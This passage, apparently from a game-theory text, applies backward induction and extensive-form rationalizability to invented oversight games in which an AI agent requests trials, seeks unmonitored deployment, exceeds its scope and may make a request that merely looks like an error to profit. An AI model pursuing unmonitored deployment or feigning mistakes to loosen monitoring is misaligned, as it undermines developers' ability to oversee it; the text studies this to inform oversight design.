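These payoffs are the same as in a well-known example by Philip Reny, except for the developer's payoff from routine review. *Revealing Sequential Rationality and Forward Induction* (Guarino, 2023) works through Reny's game and reaches the same final strategies. It lists the removal of refusal in round 3, but by the paper's own definition the removal belongs in round 2, since no strategy with a request is left after round 2.

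The developer's inference depends on the agent's payoff from an ending that never occurs. Suppose unmonitored deployment were worth 2.5 to the agent instead of 4. The agent would then always earn less by making a request than by accepting routine review, so round 1 would remove both strategies that include a request. A developer that received a request anyway would have to use R(0), which allows any explanation. It would refuse if it thought the agent would withdraw, and open a trial if it thought the agent would apply. EFR would allow both plans, while backward induction would still select refusal. Play would again end in routine review.

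### If the request was a mistake

In backward induction, as Battigalli and Catonini describe it, a player who sees an unexpected move treats it as a slip and assumes rational behaviour only from then on. In EFR, the player treats the move as deliberate whenever some rational plan could have produced it. We can compare the two plans by their payoffs in each case.

| Reason for the request | Developer refuses | Developer opens a trial and would monitor deployment |
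|---|---|---|
| The agent requested by mistake and withdraws from any trial | (1,2) | (2,1) |
| The agent hoped for unmonitored deployment and applies | (1,2) | (0,3) |

Compared with refusing, opening a trial lowers the developer's payoff by 1 if the request was a mistake and raises it by 1 if the request was deliberate. If a share *m* of requests are mistakes, a trial has an expected payoff of 3 − 2*m*, against 2 for refusing, so the trial is better when fewer than half of requests are mistakes. Neither solution concept determines *m*, because both predict that there will be no requests.

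A request gives the agent a payoff of 1 if the developer refuses and at most 2 if the developer opens a trial and monitors deployment. Routine review gives it more than either, so a rational agent chooses routine review at the start whichever plan the developer adopts.

The difference also affects how much of an agent's history the developer should consult. Suppose the developer sees only the part of the game that begins with its own answer to a request. EFR then predicts that the developer would monitor any deployment. The agent would therefore withdraw, so the developer refuses the request. If the developer learns that the agent could have had a routine review worth 3, it opens a trial instead. Meier and Perea (2024), in *Forward Induction in a Backward Inductive Manner*, regard this reversal as a weakness of EFR. They propose another concept, in which learning about earlier moves can refine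 a player's reasoning but never completely overturn it.

### Battigalli's theorem

The agreement on routine review is an instance of a general result, which Battigalli proved in 1997:

*In a finite game with perfect information and no relevant ties, every combination of extensive-form rationalizable strategies leads to the backward-induction outcome.*

The theorem holds even when the backward-induction and rationalizable strategies differ. A player may have several rationalizable strategies, and its backward-induction strategy need not be one of them, as the developer's plan in the permission game shows.

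The weighted version of the three-round review game has no relevant ties, so EFR also predicts a violation in every round. Forward induction doesn't make the threat of a rollback deter violations, even though a rollback in round 1 looks like a signal because it lowers the developer's own payoff. An agent that looks for a rational explanation of the rollback will conclude that the developer hoped to deter later violations. But this gives the developer no reason to roll back in round 3, so the agent still exceeds its scope there, and the same argument then applies to the earlier rounds. Battigalli lists the lack of reputation effects in Selten's chain-store game among EFR's unintuitive predictions.

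An observer also cannot tell from the outcome which kind of reasoning the players used. Qian (2016), in *Three Essays on Game Theory*, calls forward and backward induction "observationally indistinguishable" in such games. If an agent always submits its work for routine review, the record does not show how the developer would have answered a request. Finding out would require asking the developer for its full plan or deliberately making a request.

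### From one end point to the right one

A short argument proves part of the theorem, that EFR leaves only one end point. Suppose that after some round the remaining strategies can still lead to several end points. Then at some decision point they allow at least two moves, each of which leads to only one end point. Let *z* and *z′* be two of these end points. The game has no relevant ties, so the player who moves there prefers one of them, say *z′*. Moving toward *z* is then not a best response at this point to any conjecture about the other players' remaining strategies, so the next round removes every strategy that makes that move. The procedure therefore cannot stop while two end points remain.

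It is harder to show that the remaining end point is the one backward induction selects, because the two methods can disagree about play elsewhere in the tree. Battigalli's proof relies on *fully stable sets*, which Elon Kohlberg and Jean-François Mertens introduced. These are, roughly, sets of Nash equilibria that small disturbances of the players' strategies cannot eliminate. The proof combines four facts:

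- Each round of EFR removes only weakly dominated strategies, meaning strategies to which the player has an alternative (possibly a random mixture) that is never worse and sometimes better.
- When one removes such strategies, every fully stable set of the old game contains a fully stable set of the new one.
- Every game has a fully stable set within a single connected group of equilibria, and without relevant ties all equilibria in such a group lead to the same end point.
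- Every fully stable set contains an equilibrium with the same outcome as a subgame-perfect equilibrium.

The last two facts imply that the original game has a fully stable set in which every equilibrium leads to the backward-induction outcome. The first two imply that part of this set remains when the procedure stops. Only one end point remains at that stage, so it must be the backward-induction one.

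Battigalli took this approach from Reny, who had proved a similar result in 1992 for a related concept, *explicable equilibrium*. The proof is correct but does little to explain why the outcomes agree, and Battigalli wrote in a footnote that he knew of no more intuitive one. Heifetz and Perea later gave a direct proof that covers the cases where the two methods select different strategies. Arieli and Aumann (2013) also simplified the argument, with a version that starts from the players' beliefs about each other's rationality.

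### Removing strategies in a different order

Another proof, by Andrés Perea, has four steps and comes closest to explaining why the outcomes agree. *On non-monotonic strategic reasoning* (Catonini, 2018) extends its central result. The proof starts by describing EFR as one operation applied repeatedly. Given a set of remaining strategies, the operation keeps those that are best responses to some belief that opponents play strategies from this set, maintained for as long as the observed moves allow.

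The second step deals with the fact that, under strong belief, a more precise hypothesis about the agent can leave the developer with more reasonable plans. If the developer strongly believes that the agent will either submit or "request, then apply", it must open a trial after a request. If it strongly believes that the agent will submit, it may open one or not, because a request contradicts this belief and leaves the developer free to adopt any other. The additional plans differ only after a request, which the narrower hypothesis rules out. Perea proved more generally that, for the sets that can arise during elimination, a smaller set never allows more behaviour than a larger one at points that the smaller set still reaches. He called this property *monotonicity on reachable histories*.

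In the third step, Perea used this property to show that different orders of elimination always leave the same set of outcomes, though they may leave different strategies. EFR removes every strategy it can in each round, but one could also remove only some and leave the rest for later.

The last step is to show that backward induction is one of the possible orders. In the permission game, the two orders look like this:

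| Step | EFR removes | Backward induction removes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Request, then withdraw; open a trial, then do not monitor | Open a trial, then do not monitor |
| 2 | Request, then apply; refuse | Request, then apply |
| 3 | Nothing | Open a trial, then monitor |
| 4 | Nothing | Request, then withdraw |
| Left | Submit; open a trial, then monitor | Submit; refuse |

"Request, then withdraw" is a bad strategy from the start, but backward induction reaches the agent's first move last, so it doesn't remove this strategy until step 4, after the developer's response to a request is settled. Under EFR, the last surviving explanation for a request is that the agent will apply, so the developer opens a trial. Under backward induction, it is that the agent will withdraw, so the developer refuses. Each procedure eventually removes both explanations, so the outcome is routine review either way.

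Catonini sketches why the order of elimination can't affect outcomes. Suppose one order keeps a path of play that another removes. Then at some step, some player must have a deviation that gives it a higher payoff than staying on the path, whatever surviving response it expects. The other players didn't expect the deviation, so they could respond with any continuation that has survived until then. From these continuations one can build a set of plans for the rest of the game, each of which is a best response to beliefs about the others. Catonini then shows that the first order would have kept this kind of play too. The deviation would therefore lie on one of the paths the first order keeps, which contradicts the assumption that the deviation departs from them.

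His argument also covers games in which players sometimes move simultaneously but always see what happened before. In these games, backward reasoning may allow several outcomes, which include every EFR outcome. Battigalli's theorem follows as a special case, because backward induction allows only one outcome when there is perfect information and no relevant ties.

### When the players already share an expectation

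EFR assumes no expectations beyond those that follow from the players' reasoning. But a developer might have a reputation for refusing requests, so that the agent is certain of refusal from the start and the developer knows this. Catonini studies EFR with such additional beliefs and notes that they can lead to a completely different outcome, even with perfect information and no relevant ties.

The permission game has this feature if monitored deployment is worth 3.5 to the agent. Without any prior expectation, backward induction and EFR both predict that the agent makes a request and play ends in monitored deployment, at (3.5,3). If the agent is instead certain that the developer would refuse, it submits, because it expects 3 from routine review and 1 from a request. A developer that received a request anyway would have to conclude that the agent was not rational or did not expect refusal.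 In the version of EFR that Catonini calls Strong-Δ-Rationalizability, the developer then gives up its belief that the agent is rational. It may think that the agent will withdraw from a trial, which would make refusing its best response. The agent's expectation of refusal is therefore consistent with the developer's reasoning, and play ends in routine review, which gives the developer 4 instead of 3.

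The result depends on which belief the developer gives up. It could keep believing that the agent is rational and conclude that the agent didn't expect refusal. The developer would then take the request as a sign that the agent plans to apply, and would open a trial. An agent that foresaw this could no longer be certain of refusal. Catonini's *Selective Rationalizability* follows this rule, and no strategies survive it here.

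An understanding that the agent will submit doesn't work either if it doesn't cover requests, because the agent then has no reason to expect refusal and does better by making a request. Catonini proves that a shared belief in a particular path of play cannot produce an outcome that EFR excludes. For a developer that wants to discourage requests, the useful expectation is therefore about how it would answer one, even though it hopes never to have to.

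### Rankings and attitudes to risk

When the game has no chance moves, backward induction needs only each player's ranking of the endings. EFR uses expected payoffs, so it seems to require more, including each player's attitude toward risk. This would be a serious drawback in oversight problems, where even a ranking is hard to establish for an AI agent.

Battigalli identified a class of games in which the ranking is enough at every round. Take any two decision points of the same player that lie on different branches. His condition holds if, for each such pair, at least one of the following is true:

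- The player has no earlier decision point that comes before both.
- The player's own move separates the two branches.
- After at least one of the two points, no other player moves.

When all of a player's decision points lie on a single path and there are no relevant ties, each round of EFR eliminates exactly the weakly dominated strategies, and the elimination requires only the players' rankings of outcomes. The permission game has this single-path structure. The three-round review game does not, because the developer's possible reactions to a violation in round 1 lead to different branches on which both players move again.

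Outside this class, numbers can affect the intermediate rounds. Faruk Gul and Reny found an example that exposed a mistake in an earlier version of Battigalli's paper. It also happens in an invented game where a developer has two test environments. The agent either submits its work, for payoffs (2,5), or requests a trial. The developer then either refuses, for (0,3), or opens a trial in environment A or B. The agent then stops or applies for approval, and the developer answers the application.

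| Trial | Agent stops | Agent applies, developer approves | Agent applies, developer rejects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment A | (1,0) | (3,6) | (0,−2) |
| Environment B | (1,1) | (3,7) | (0,−1) |

Round 1 removes the agent's plan to request a trial and then stop in both environments, because that plan earns at most 1 instead of 2. It also removes every plan in which the developer would reject an application. The developer now knows that an agent that makes a request would apply in at least one environment, but not which one. The agent might stop in either environment, so neither is certain to be better than refusing. But whatever probabilities the developer assigns, at least one environment gives it an expected payoff of 3.5 or more, so round 2 removes refusal.

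If refusing is worth 4 to the developer instead of 3, the developer still ranks the endings in the same order, but refusal survives round 2. Round 3 then removes it, because by then the developer can expect the agent to apply in either environment. The change affects how long the reasoning takes, but both versions end with a request, a trial in environment B and approval.

Guarino proves that this holds generally. His version of EFR uses only rankings, and keeps a strategy if it is a best response for *some* payoffs with the right ranking and some suitable beliefs. With perfect information and no relevant ties, it also leads to the backward-induction outcome. The proof relies on a result by Leslie Marx and Jeroen Swinkels. They showed that the order in which weakly dominated strategies are eliminated doesn't affect the outcome if, whenever a player is indifferent between two of its strategies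 given what the others do, switching between them doesn't change anyone else's payoff. Games without relevant ties meet this condition because a player that changes the ending also changes its own payoff.

This result requires perfect information. In another of Guarino's examples, one player chooses whether to stay out or enter a game in which both players move simultaneously. If the players' attitudes to risk are known, EFR leaves a single outcome. If only their rankings of the outcomes are known, EFR rules out staying out but none of the six outcomes that can follow entry.

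Qian goes further and allows preferences that can't be explained as maximizing expected payoffs, such as a strong aversion to unknown probabilities. He requires only that players prefer a sure higher payoff to a sure lower one, and that the allowed preferences include all those that can be explained that way. The outcome is still the backward-induction one in games without payoff ties.

The developer's plan can change under Qian's weaker assumptions. If the developer considers every preference that meets Qian's minimal requirement, it can no longer eliminate "request, then withdraw" in round 1, because some agent might have the odd preference of an uncertain choice between 1 and 2 over a certain 3. The elimination then follows the same order as backward induction, and the developer ends up refusing requests. EFR's plan of opening a trial therefore depends on the developer knowing more about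 the agent's attitude to uncertainty than it needs to know to predict the outcome.

### A test with a random result

Oversight often includes tests whose results nobody can predict, such as an attempt by outside experts to make the agent misbehave. Suppose the agent undergoes such a test after it applies for full deployment, and both sides see the result. The agent passes with probability *p*. If it fails, the developer's options and payoffs are the same as before. If it passes, unmonitored deployment is safe and worth 4 to each player, while monitored deployment still gives (0,3).

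The developer now deploys without monitoring after a pass and with monitoring after a failure. Applying is therefore worth 4*p* to the agent. The agent compares this with 2 from withdrawing and, at the start, also with 3 from routine review.

| Probability of passing | Answer to a request under backward induction | Answer to a request under EFR | Predicted course of play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1/2 | Refuse | Open a trial | Routine review |
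| Between 1/2 and 3/4 | Open a trial | Open a trial | Routine review |
| Above 3/4 | Open a trial | Open a trial | Request, trial and application, then deployment according to the test result |

Backward induction and extensive-form rationalizability agree on the course of play in all three cases. When *p* is above 3/4, the prediction is a probability for each of two end points rather than a single end point. With *p* = 0.8, the game ends in unmonitored deployment 80% of the time and in monitored deployment otherwise, and the expected payoffs are 3.2 for the agent and 3.8 for the developer.

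Rankings are no longer enough, because the agent has to weigh a chance of unmonitored deployment against a guaranteed alternative. With *p* = 0.4, applying is worth 0.4 × 4 = 1.6 to the agent, so it submits its work for routine review. If unmonitored deployment were worth 10 to the agent instead of 4, whatever the test result, it would rank the endings the same way. The developer would still monitor after a failure, so applying would be worth 0.4 × 10 = 4, and the agent would apply.

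The condition on ties also has to change. At exactly *p* = 3/4, the agent expects 3 from a request and gets 3 from routine review, so backward induction allows both, although no two end points form a relevant tie. For games with chance moves, Battigalli therefore requires that whenever a player can change the probabilities of the end points by switching strategies, the switch also changes that player's expected payoff. He shows that under this condition EFR still removes every strategy that is weakly dominated by another single strategy. Qian adds that his own approach extends easily to chance moves.

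## What must the developer and the agent believe about each other?

Neither backward induction nor EFR predicts that the agent will make a request in the permission game. If the developer receives one anyway, it refuses under backward induction and opens a trial under EFR. Both responses are rational, so the difference must come from what the developer believes about the agent after the request.

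### Aumann's theorem

Robert Aumann gave the best-known justification of backward induction in *Backward induction and common knowledge of rationality* (1995):

*In a finite game with perfect information and no relevant ties, if the players' rationality is common knowledge at the start, play reaches the backward-induction outcome.*

His model is a set of possible *states*, each of which specifies a full strategy for every player. A player knows a fact if the fact holds in every state it cannot distinguish from the actual one. Each player knows its own strategy. A player is *rational* if, at each of its decision points, it knows of no other strategy that would give it a higher payoff from there on.

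This definition only requires a player to avoid strategies that it knows to be inferior, but it applies at every decision point, including those the player knows the game will never reach. Aumann calls this *substantive rationality*.

In the permission game, the proof follows the backward-induction calculation. A rational developer plans to monitor at move 4. The agent knows this and plans to withdraw. The developer knows that and plans to refuse, so the agent submits its work. Each step uses one more level of "everybody knows that everybody knows". Apt and Simon show that the assumptions are consistent by giving a model with a single state, in which both players follow their backward-induction strategies.

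### A request contradicts the common knowledge

The proof relies on what the developer would do after a request. But if rationality is common knowledge, everybody knows that the agent will submit, so a request would show that some of this supposed knowledge was false. The developer would then need a reason to keep trusting the rest of it, including the prediction that the agent will withdraw from a trial.

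In *Rationality and Backward Induction*, Binmore argues that a rational player stays on the predicted path because of what would happen if it left. Leaving would be irrational, so the other players would be foolish not to treat it as evidence about that player when they plan their responses. Binmore first questioned backward induction in 1987, and Reny and Robert Stalnaker were among those who then studied the problem formally. In *Belief revision in games*, Stalnaker (1998) argues that whether a choice is rational depends on what players believe now and on how they would revise those beliefs after a surprise.

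In the permission game, a rational agent makes a request only if it assigns unmonitored deployment a probability of at least two thirds, and a rational developer never deploys without monitoring. So after a request, the developer cannot believe both that the agent has been rational all along and that the agent is certain of the developer's rationality. If the developer gives up the first belief but still expects rational behaviour from then on, it expects the agent to withdraw. If it gives up the second instead, it expects the agent to apply.

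A third possibility is that the developer expects more irrational behaviour. *Epistemic foundation of the backward induction paradox* (Asheim and Brunnschweiler, 2023) describes how a player that sees one departure from backward induction may expect another, which can make it worthwhile for that player to depart too. That response may make the first departure profitable.

This can happen in the permission game if withdrawing from a trial gives the agent 3.2 instead of 2. Backward induction still predicts routine review, because the agent would withdraw from a trial and the developer would therefore refuse one. But suppose the developer takes a request as a sign that the agent is error-prone and thinks it more likely than not that the agent will apply by mistake. The developer then expects a higher payoff from opening a trial than from refusing. An agent that foresees this can benefit from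 making a request that looks like an error, because it can then withdraw and get 3.2 instead of 3.

Asheim and Brunnschweiler point out that this argument doesn't apply to a game where each player chooses only once on any path, because no player then has a later choice to predict from the first. In the permission game, both players may have to choose twice.

### Rationality only where play goes

Aumann (1998), in *On the Centipede Game*, maintains that the objection is unsound and shows that one can avoid it in some games. He replaces substantive rationality with *material rationality*, which requires players to act rationally only at the decision points that play reaches. In the centipede game, where two players take turns stopping or continuing, common knowledge of material rationality implies that the first player stops at once. Otherwise, some later move would be the last that play could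 reach, and the player moving just before it would do better to stop.

The same method works in the permission game. Unmonitored deployment cannot occur, because it would require the developer to choose irrationally at a point that play reached. The agent therefore knows that applying would give it 0, while withdrawing would give it 2, so a rational agent never applies. A request can then yield only 1 or 2, so the agent submits. This argument doesn't depend on how the developer would interpret a request, but it also doesn't establish how the developer should answer one.

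In other games, common knowledge of material rationality allows outcomes that backward induction excludes. An example is the earlier two-move game, in which the developer answers a request by granting a limited trial or scrapping the agent. Suppose both players know that the agent will submit and that the developer would scrap it after a request. The agent is then right to submit, and the developer is materially rational because it never has to move.

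Stalnaker's objection is a model in which substantive rationality is common knowledge and play still departs from backward induction. Halpern's *Substantive Rationality and Backward Induction* traces the apparent contradiction with Aumann's theorem to different readings of the phrase "if the player were to reach this point". Halpern's model adds a rule that selects, for each state and each decision point, the nearest state in which play reaches that point. Aumann requires the player to be rational given what it knows in the original state, while Stalnaker requires it to be rational in the nearest state, where its beliefs may differ.

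The two readings can lead to different outcomes. Monitored deployment is the backward-induction outcome if it is worth 3.5 to the agent. Consider a state in which the agent submits because the developer would refuse a request, and both players know each other's strategies. If there were a trial, the agent would apply and the developer would monitor. But in the nearest state with a request, the developer doubts the agent's rationality and expects it to withdraw, so refusing is reasonable. On Stalnaker's reading, it is common knowledge that both players are substantively rational, yet play ends in routine review. On Aumann's reading, the developer is irrational because it knows from the start that the agent would apply.

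*Belief Revision in Games of Perfect Information* (Clausing, 2004) reaches a similar conclusion in a formal model. Even true common belief in rationality before the game does not imply backward induction without an added condition on "forward belief". The debate has therefore moved from what players know at the start to what they still believe after an unexpected move.

### Taking the request as given

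*Backward Induction versus Forward Induction Reasoning* (Perea, 2010) represents backward-induction reasoning as *common belief in future rationality*. At every point in the game, each player believes that its opponents will choose rationally from then on, that they believe the same about their own opponents, and so on. The definition doesn't restrict what players believe about past choices.

Under common belief in future rationality, the developer can dismiss a request as a mistake while still believing that the agent expects monitoring and will choose rationally in a trial. The developer therefore expects that the agent would withdraw, and refuses the request. In games with perfect information and no relevant ties, this common belief leaves each player only its backward-induction strategy.

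Players never have to abandon this assumption after a surprise, because it concerns only later moves. A developer that holds it believes at every point that the agent holds it too, whatever the agent has done. This removes the conflict that a request creates in Aumann's setting.

In *A doxastic behavioral characterization of generalized backward induction*, Bonanno (2014) also removes the hypothetical plans. His model records only the players' choices and their beliefs when they choose. A player chooses irrationally only if it believes that another action would guarantee it a higher payoff. Play follows backward induction if the players are rational when they move, believe that later movers will be rational, believe that later movers will believe this of those who move after them, and so on.

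Binmore's complaint about evidence applies to both versions, because both assume that an irrational request is no evidence of how the agent will behave in a trial. That assumption may be false if the agent makes errors for a lasting reason.

In Perea (2004), *Minimal Belief Revision leads to Backward Induction*, a surprised player still believes that the opponent is following an optimal strategy, and instead revises its beliefs about the opponent's preferences as little as possible. After a request, for example, the developer might conclude that the agent prefers refusal to routine review. That would explain the request without changing the developer's belief about how the agent compares withdrawal with monitored deployment. The developer would still expect the agent to withdraw, and would refuse.

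### Explaining the request

Battigalli and Siniscalchi (2002) derived EFR from a different assumption, based on strong belief. A player strongly believes a claim if it assigns the claim probability 1 as long as the observed moves do not contradict it (Battigalli and Friedenberg 2012 use the same definition). *Rationality and common strong belief in rationality* means that each player is rational, strongly believes that its opponents are rational, strongly believes that its opponents are rational and strongly believe that their own opponents are rational, and so on. The strategies that fit this assumption are exactly the extensive-form rationalizable ones.

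The two assumptions lead the developer to opposite conclusions after a request:

| After a request, the developer believes that … | Common belief in future rationality | Common strong belief in rationality |
|---|---|---|
| the agent made the request | by mistake | because it gave unmonitored deployment a probability of at least two thirds |
| in a trial, the agent would expect | monitoring | a good chance of no monitoring |
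| in a trial, the agent would | withdraw | apply |
| **The developer's best plan** | **Refuse** | **Open a trial, then monitor** |

Under strong belief, the developer treats the request as evidence, as Binmore demands, but only about the agent's beliefs. As long as the request has some rational explanation, the developer must conclude that the agent misjudged the developer, not that the agent was careless. Perea points out that a developer that satisfies common strong belief in rationality must therefore believe, after a request, that the agent does not satisfy it, because no agent that believes in the developer's rationality would make the request.

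In perfect-information games without relevant ties, an outcome is consistent with these conditions exactly when backward induction selects it. Battigalli and Siniscalchi's formulation and proof of this result are complex. Arieli and Aumann give a simpler version and show that the result still holds when a more compelling standard of rationality replaces expected-payoff maximization.

### When the model leaves out some beliefs

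A developer that strongly believes in the agent's rationality must still believe the agent is rational after a request, provided that some rational agent in the model could have made it. Formal models assign each player a *type*, which fixes what the player believes at every point about the opponent's strategy and type. If every type of agent in the model expects monitoring, no rational type makes a request. Strong belief in rationality then doesn't restrict what the developer believes after a request, so it may refuse.

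For this reason, the characterization of EFR requires a complete model, which includes every possible system of conditional beliefs. Perea notes that such a model exists for every finite game but must be infinite. Common belief in future rationality requires only finitely many types, because the developer never has to imagine an agent that violates the assumption.

A developer that has monitored every full deployment for years may have good reason to exclude types that expect no monitoring, if the agent has this record. With the original payoffs, excluding them can change the developer's plan but not the outcome, because any agent that believes the developer is rational expects monitoring. It therefore gets at most 2 from a request, so it submits.

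The outcome can change if monitored deployment is worth 3.5 to the agent and every type of agent in the model is certain that the developer will refuse a request. No rational type would then make a request, so the developer may refuse one, and play ends in routine review, as under Catonini's Strong-Δ-Rationalizability. Rationality and common strong belief in rationality hold here, although in a complete model they would lead to monitored deployment.

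Excluding types can make a threat credible only if some belief about the agent would justify carrying it out. In the two-move game, scrapping the agent gives the developer 1 instead of 3 whatever it believes about the agent, so an agent that believes the developer is rational will not expect to be scrapped. But refusing a trial is the developer's best choice if the agent would withdraw, so a restriction on the agent's beliefs can support the refusal.

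### Cautious players

Players in these models may be certain that an opponent will not use some strategy, but a cautious player never rules out any strategy completely. This caution seems hard to combine with a firm belief that the opponent is rational. De Vito (2025) combines the two in *Prudent Rationalizability and the Best Rationalization Principle* by using infinitesimal probabilities, which are positive but smaller than any positive real number.

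De Vito defines a cautious form of strong belief. As long as the observed moves are consistent with a hypothesis, the player regards every strategy that fits the hypothesis and could have produced those moves as infinitely more likely than any strategy that does not fit. This leads to *prudent rationalizability*, a solution concept that Heifetz and colleagues introduced in 2021. De Vito proves that it allows exactly the strategies that survive the removal of all weakly dominated strategies in each round.

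In the permission game, the cautious agent submits and the cautious developer plans to open a trial and then monitor, as under EFR. Caution also gives the developer a reason to prefer this plan before the game begins. If the developer were certain that the agent would submit, it would expect 4 from every plan. A cautious developer assigns an infinitesimal probability to a request and considers the agent infinitely more likely to apply than to withdraw after making one, so opening a trial is slightly better than refusing.

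In other games, caution excludes strategies that extensive-form rationalizability allows. Suppose the agent gets a payoff of 3 from routine review, and from a request it gets 3 if the developer approves and 1 if the developer refuses. The developer prefers to approve. An agent that is certain of approval may make the request, because it expects 3 from both options. A cautious agent chooses routine review, because it never completely rules out refusal.

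De Vito discusses the tension between caution and forward induction that arises when an unexpected move makes sense only as the choice of an incautious player. Prudent rationalizability gives priority to caution, so the other players continue to believe that the player was cautious, even if this means its strategy was not extensive-form rationalizable.

### Does an AI agent meet these assumptions?

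An AI agent's beliefs need only be probabilities that help explain its choices, just as its payoffs need only rank outcomes. The theorems apply if the agent behaves as though it had such beliefs and kept the same preferences throughout the game.

Predicting the outcome of the permission game requires few assumptions about what the players believe about each other. The agent must have the stated ranking, choose accordingly and expect monitoring at move 4. It needs no beliefs about the developer's beliefs. But in the three-round review game, the backward-induction argument for the agent's first violation uses a chain of five beliefs, in which the agent believes that the developer believes that the agent believes, and so on, ending with the developer's rationality in round 3. Each additional round adds two beliefs to the chain. An agent that doubts any belief in the chain may have reason to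 fear a rollback.

Bonanno notes that treating the game as common knowledge includes assuming that the players know each other's preferences. We can reasonably assume that a player knows its own preferences, but assuming that it knows its opponents' is much more demanding, especially if these include attitudes to risk. An AI agent might not have one stable ranking of outcomes. Its choices could vary with the wording of its instructions or change after an update.

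Unstable preferences are a greater problem for the plan that follows from strong belief, because that plan uses the agent's choice at move 1 to predict its choice at move 3. The prediction assumes that the agent's preferences stay the same between the two moves. A developer who instead treats the request as a mistake and refuses it needs to know only whether the agent would prefer to withdraw or apply once a trial had begun.

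The agent must also know enough about the developer's payoffs to predict whether the developer will monitor it. Suppose the agent thinks applying would lead to unmonitored deployment with probability *u*. In a trial, it would apply if 4*u* > 2, that is, if *u* is above one half. At the start, it would make a request only if *u* were above three quarters, even if it were sure of getting a trial. Between these values, making a request is a mistake, but the agent would still apply afterwards. So even if the developer knows the request was a mistake, it cannot infer that the agent will withdraw. The developer can make withdrawal more likely by publicly committing to monitor every full deployment.

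A developer has good reason to treat an odd move by a present-day agent as an error rather than part of a plan. The reports on GPT-6.1 Astra, for example, give no sign that it planned around OpenAI's later responses. An agent might also request permissions simply because similar tasks in its training included such requests.

Requests are stronger evidence of a plan when they belong to a longer sequence of actions that all lead toward wider access, or when they become more frequent as monitoring becomes less likely. Random error would not produce either pattern, but training that rewards completed tasks could, if wider access helps to complete them.

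The cause of the request affects the developer's decision only by changing the probability *a* that the agent would apply in a trial. Opening a trial is worth 1 + 2*a* to the developer and refusing is worth 2, so a trial is better if *a* is above one half. The earlier calculation, in which a share *m* of requests were mistaken, assumed that no agent would make a second mistake. If an agent that made a request by mistake would also apply by mistake with probability *e*, then *a* = 1 − *m*(1 − *e*).

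Suppose 80% of requests are mistakes. If the agent never errs again after a mistaken request, *a* is 0.2 and the developer should refuse. If it errs again half the time, *a* is 0.6 and the developer should open a trial. A developer can therefore agree that most requests are mistakes and still reject the backward-induction answer, because one mistake may be followed by another.

Unlike most players, a developer can run the same agent many times from the same decision point, so it can measure *a* directly in simulated trials. In half of the runs, the developer can also tell the agent that every full deployment is monitored. If requests become rarer in those runs, the agent was probably responding to the chance of unmonitored deployment, which is evidence that the requests are part of a plan. If they do not, the requests may be errors, or the agent may value something that the assumed payoffs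 omit. These measurements are useful only if the agent behaves the same way in simulated and real trials.

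## What happens when one side is indifferent?

Aumann's theorem and Battigalli's both assume that the game has no relevant ties, but oversight can easily produce them. A developer may regard two ways of deploying an agent as equally good, or an agent may do its task equally well with or without a given permission. Whether such a tie changes the outcome depends on who is indifferent and on what the other player stands to gain or lose.

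### Which ties are relevant

Whether a tie between two end points is relevant depends only on the payoffs of the player whose move separates them, meaning the player who moves at the last decision point on the way to both. In Battigalli's equivalent test, a game has no relevant ties exactly when any change in one player's strategy that changes the ending also changes that player's payoff.

Many equal payoffs pass this test. If the developer in the permission game valued monitored deployment at 4, the same as routine review, there would be no relevant tie, because the agent's first move separates those two endings and the developer never chooses between them.

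Even a relevant tie may not change the outcome. In the earlier tie between a refusal and a failed trial, for example, the agent submits its work either way.

### One changed number

Now suppose the developer values unmonitored deployment at 3, the same as monitored deployment. Perhaps it now trusts the agent a little more, and the safety it gains from monitoring exactly offsets the drawbacks. All other payoffs stay the same. Move 4 then leads to (0,3) with monitoring and (4,3) without, and backward induction can select either.

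| Developer's choice at move 4 | Agent in a trial | Developer's answer to a request | Agent at the start | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor | Withdraw | Refuse | Submit | Routine review (3,4) |
| Do not monitor | Apply | Open a trial | Request | Unmonitored deployment (4,3) |

The rows are the only subgame-perfect equilibria in which neither player randomises. Once play reaches move 4, the developer gets the same payoff whatever happens there. But the agent's expectations about move 4 still matter to the developer, because the developer gets 4 from routine review and only 3 from any deployment.

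An indifferent developer may also randomise. Let *q* be the probability that it deploys without monitoring. As in the earlier examples, the agent applies in a trial if *q* is above 1/2, and it makes the request only if 4*q* > 3, that is, if *q* is above 3/4. At exactly 3/4, the agent is also indifferent. In a subgame-perfect equilibrium, monitored deployment can occur with probability at most 1/4, because a higher chance of monitoring would keep the agent from making the request.

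EFR has no such limit. Round 1 removes "request, then withdraw", as before, but it no longer removes "open a trial, then do not monitor", because that plan now does as well as monitoring. In round 2, the developer concludes that an agent that makes a request will apply. Opening a trial is then worth 3 to the developer and refusing is worth 2, so refusal is removed. Later rounds remove nothing more, so the agent may still submit or apply, and the developer may still monitor or not.

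Three endings remain: routine review, unmonitored deployment and monitored deployment. In the last, the agent makes the request because it assigns unmonitored deployment a probability of at least 3/4, but it receives 0. Its belief is wrong, though consistent with the developer's payoffs. Equilibrium rules out this ending occurring with certainty only because it requires the agent's expectation to match what the developer does.

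A result by Makoto Shimoji and Joel Watson helps explain why EFR stops here. As Chen and Micali restate it in *The order independence of iterated dominance in extensive games*, a strategy is extensive-form rationalizable if and only if it survives the repeated removal of all *conditionally dominated* strategies. A strategy is conditionally dominated if, at some point it allows play to reach, it does strictly worse than some alternative against everything the opponent might still be doing there. A player that is indifferent between two moves never does strictly worse with one than with the other, so there are no grounds for removing either.

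In Battigalli's own example, the first player moves left or right, and the second player then answers but is indifferent between its two answers in both cases. Extensive-form rationalizability (EFR) removes nothing here, but equilibrium excludes a combination in which the first player moves right although the second player's planned answers make left better. EFR removes more in the permission game, where it rules out a refused request and an abandoned trial, because the developer is indifferent at only one of its two moves.

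### When everyone is indifferent together

Ties do no harm if nobody else cares how the indifferent player resolves them. A developer might be able to refuse a request by email or in a ticketing system, with no consequences for either side. Marx and Swinkels (1997), in *Order independence for iterated weak dominance*, built a general theory around this kind of case. Their condition has the name *transference of decisionmaker indifference*:

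*If a player gets the same payoff from two of its strategies, given what the others do, then every other player also gets the same payoff from both.*

Marx and Swinkels's condition requires that, for every player *i*, all strategies *r* and *t* of that player, and all strategies *s* of the others, u*ᵢ*(*r*, *s*) = u*ᵢ*(*t*, *s*) implies u*ⱼ*(*r*, *s*) = u*ⱼ*(*t*, *s*) for every player *j*. The condition allows any number of ties. Østerdal (2003), in *Iterated weak dominance and subgame dominance*, contrasts it with the older assumption of strict preferences over outcomes, under which two endings that are equal for one player must be equal for all. Marx and Swinkels's condition compares only endings that one player can switch between by changing only its own strategy.

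Apt and Simon prove the consequence for backward induction, which they find implicit in Marx and Swinkels's work:

*In a finite game with perfect information that satisfies the condition, all subgame-perfect equilibria give the same payoffs.*

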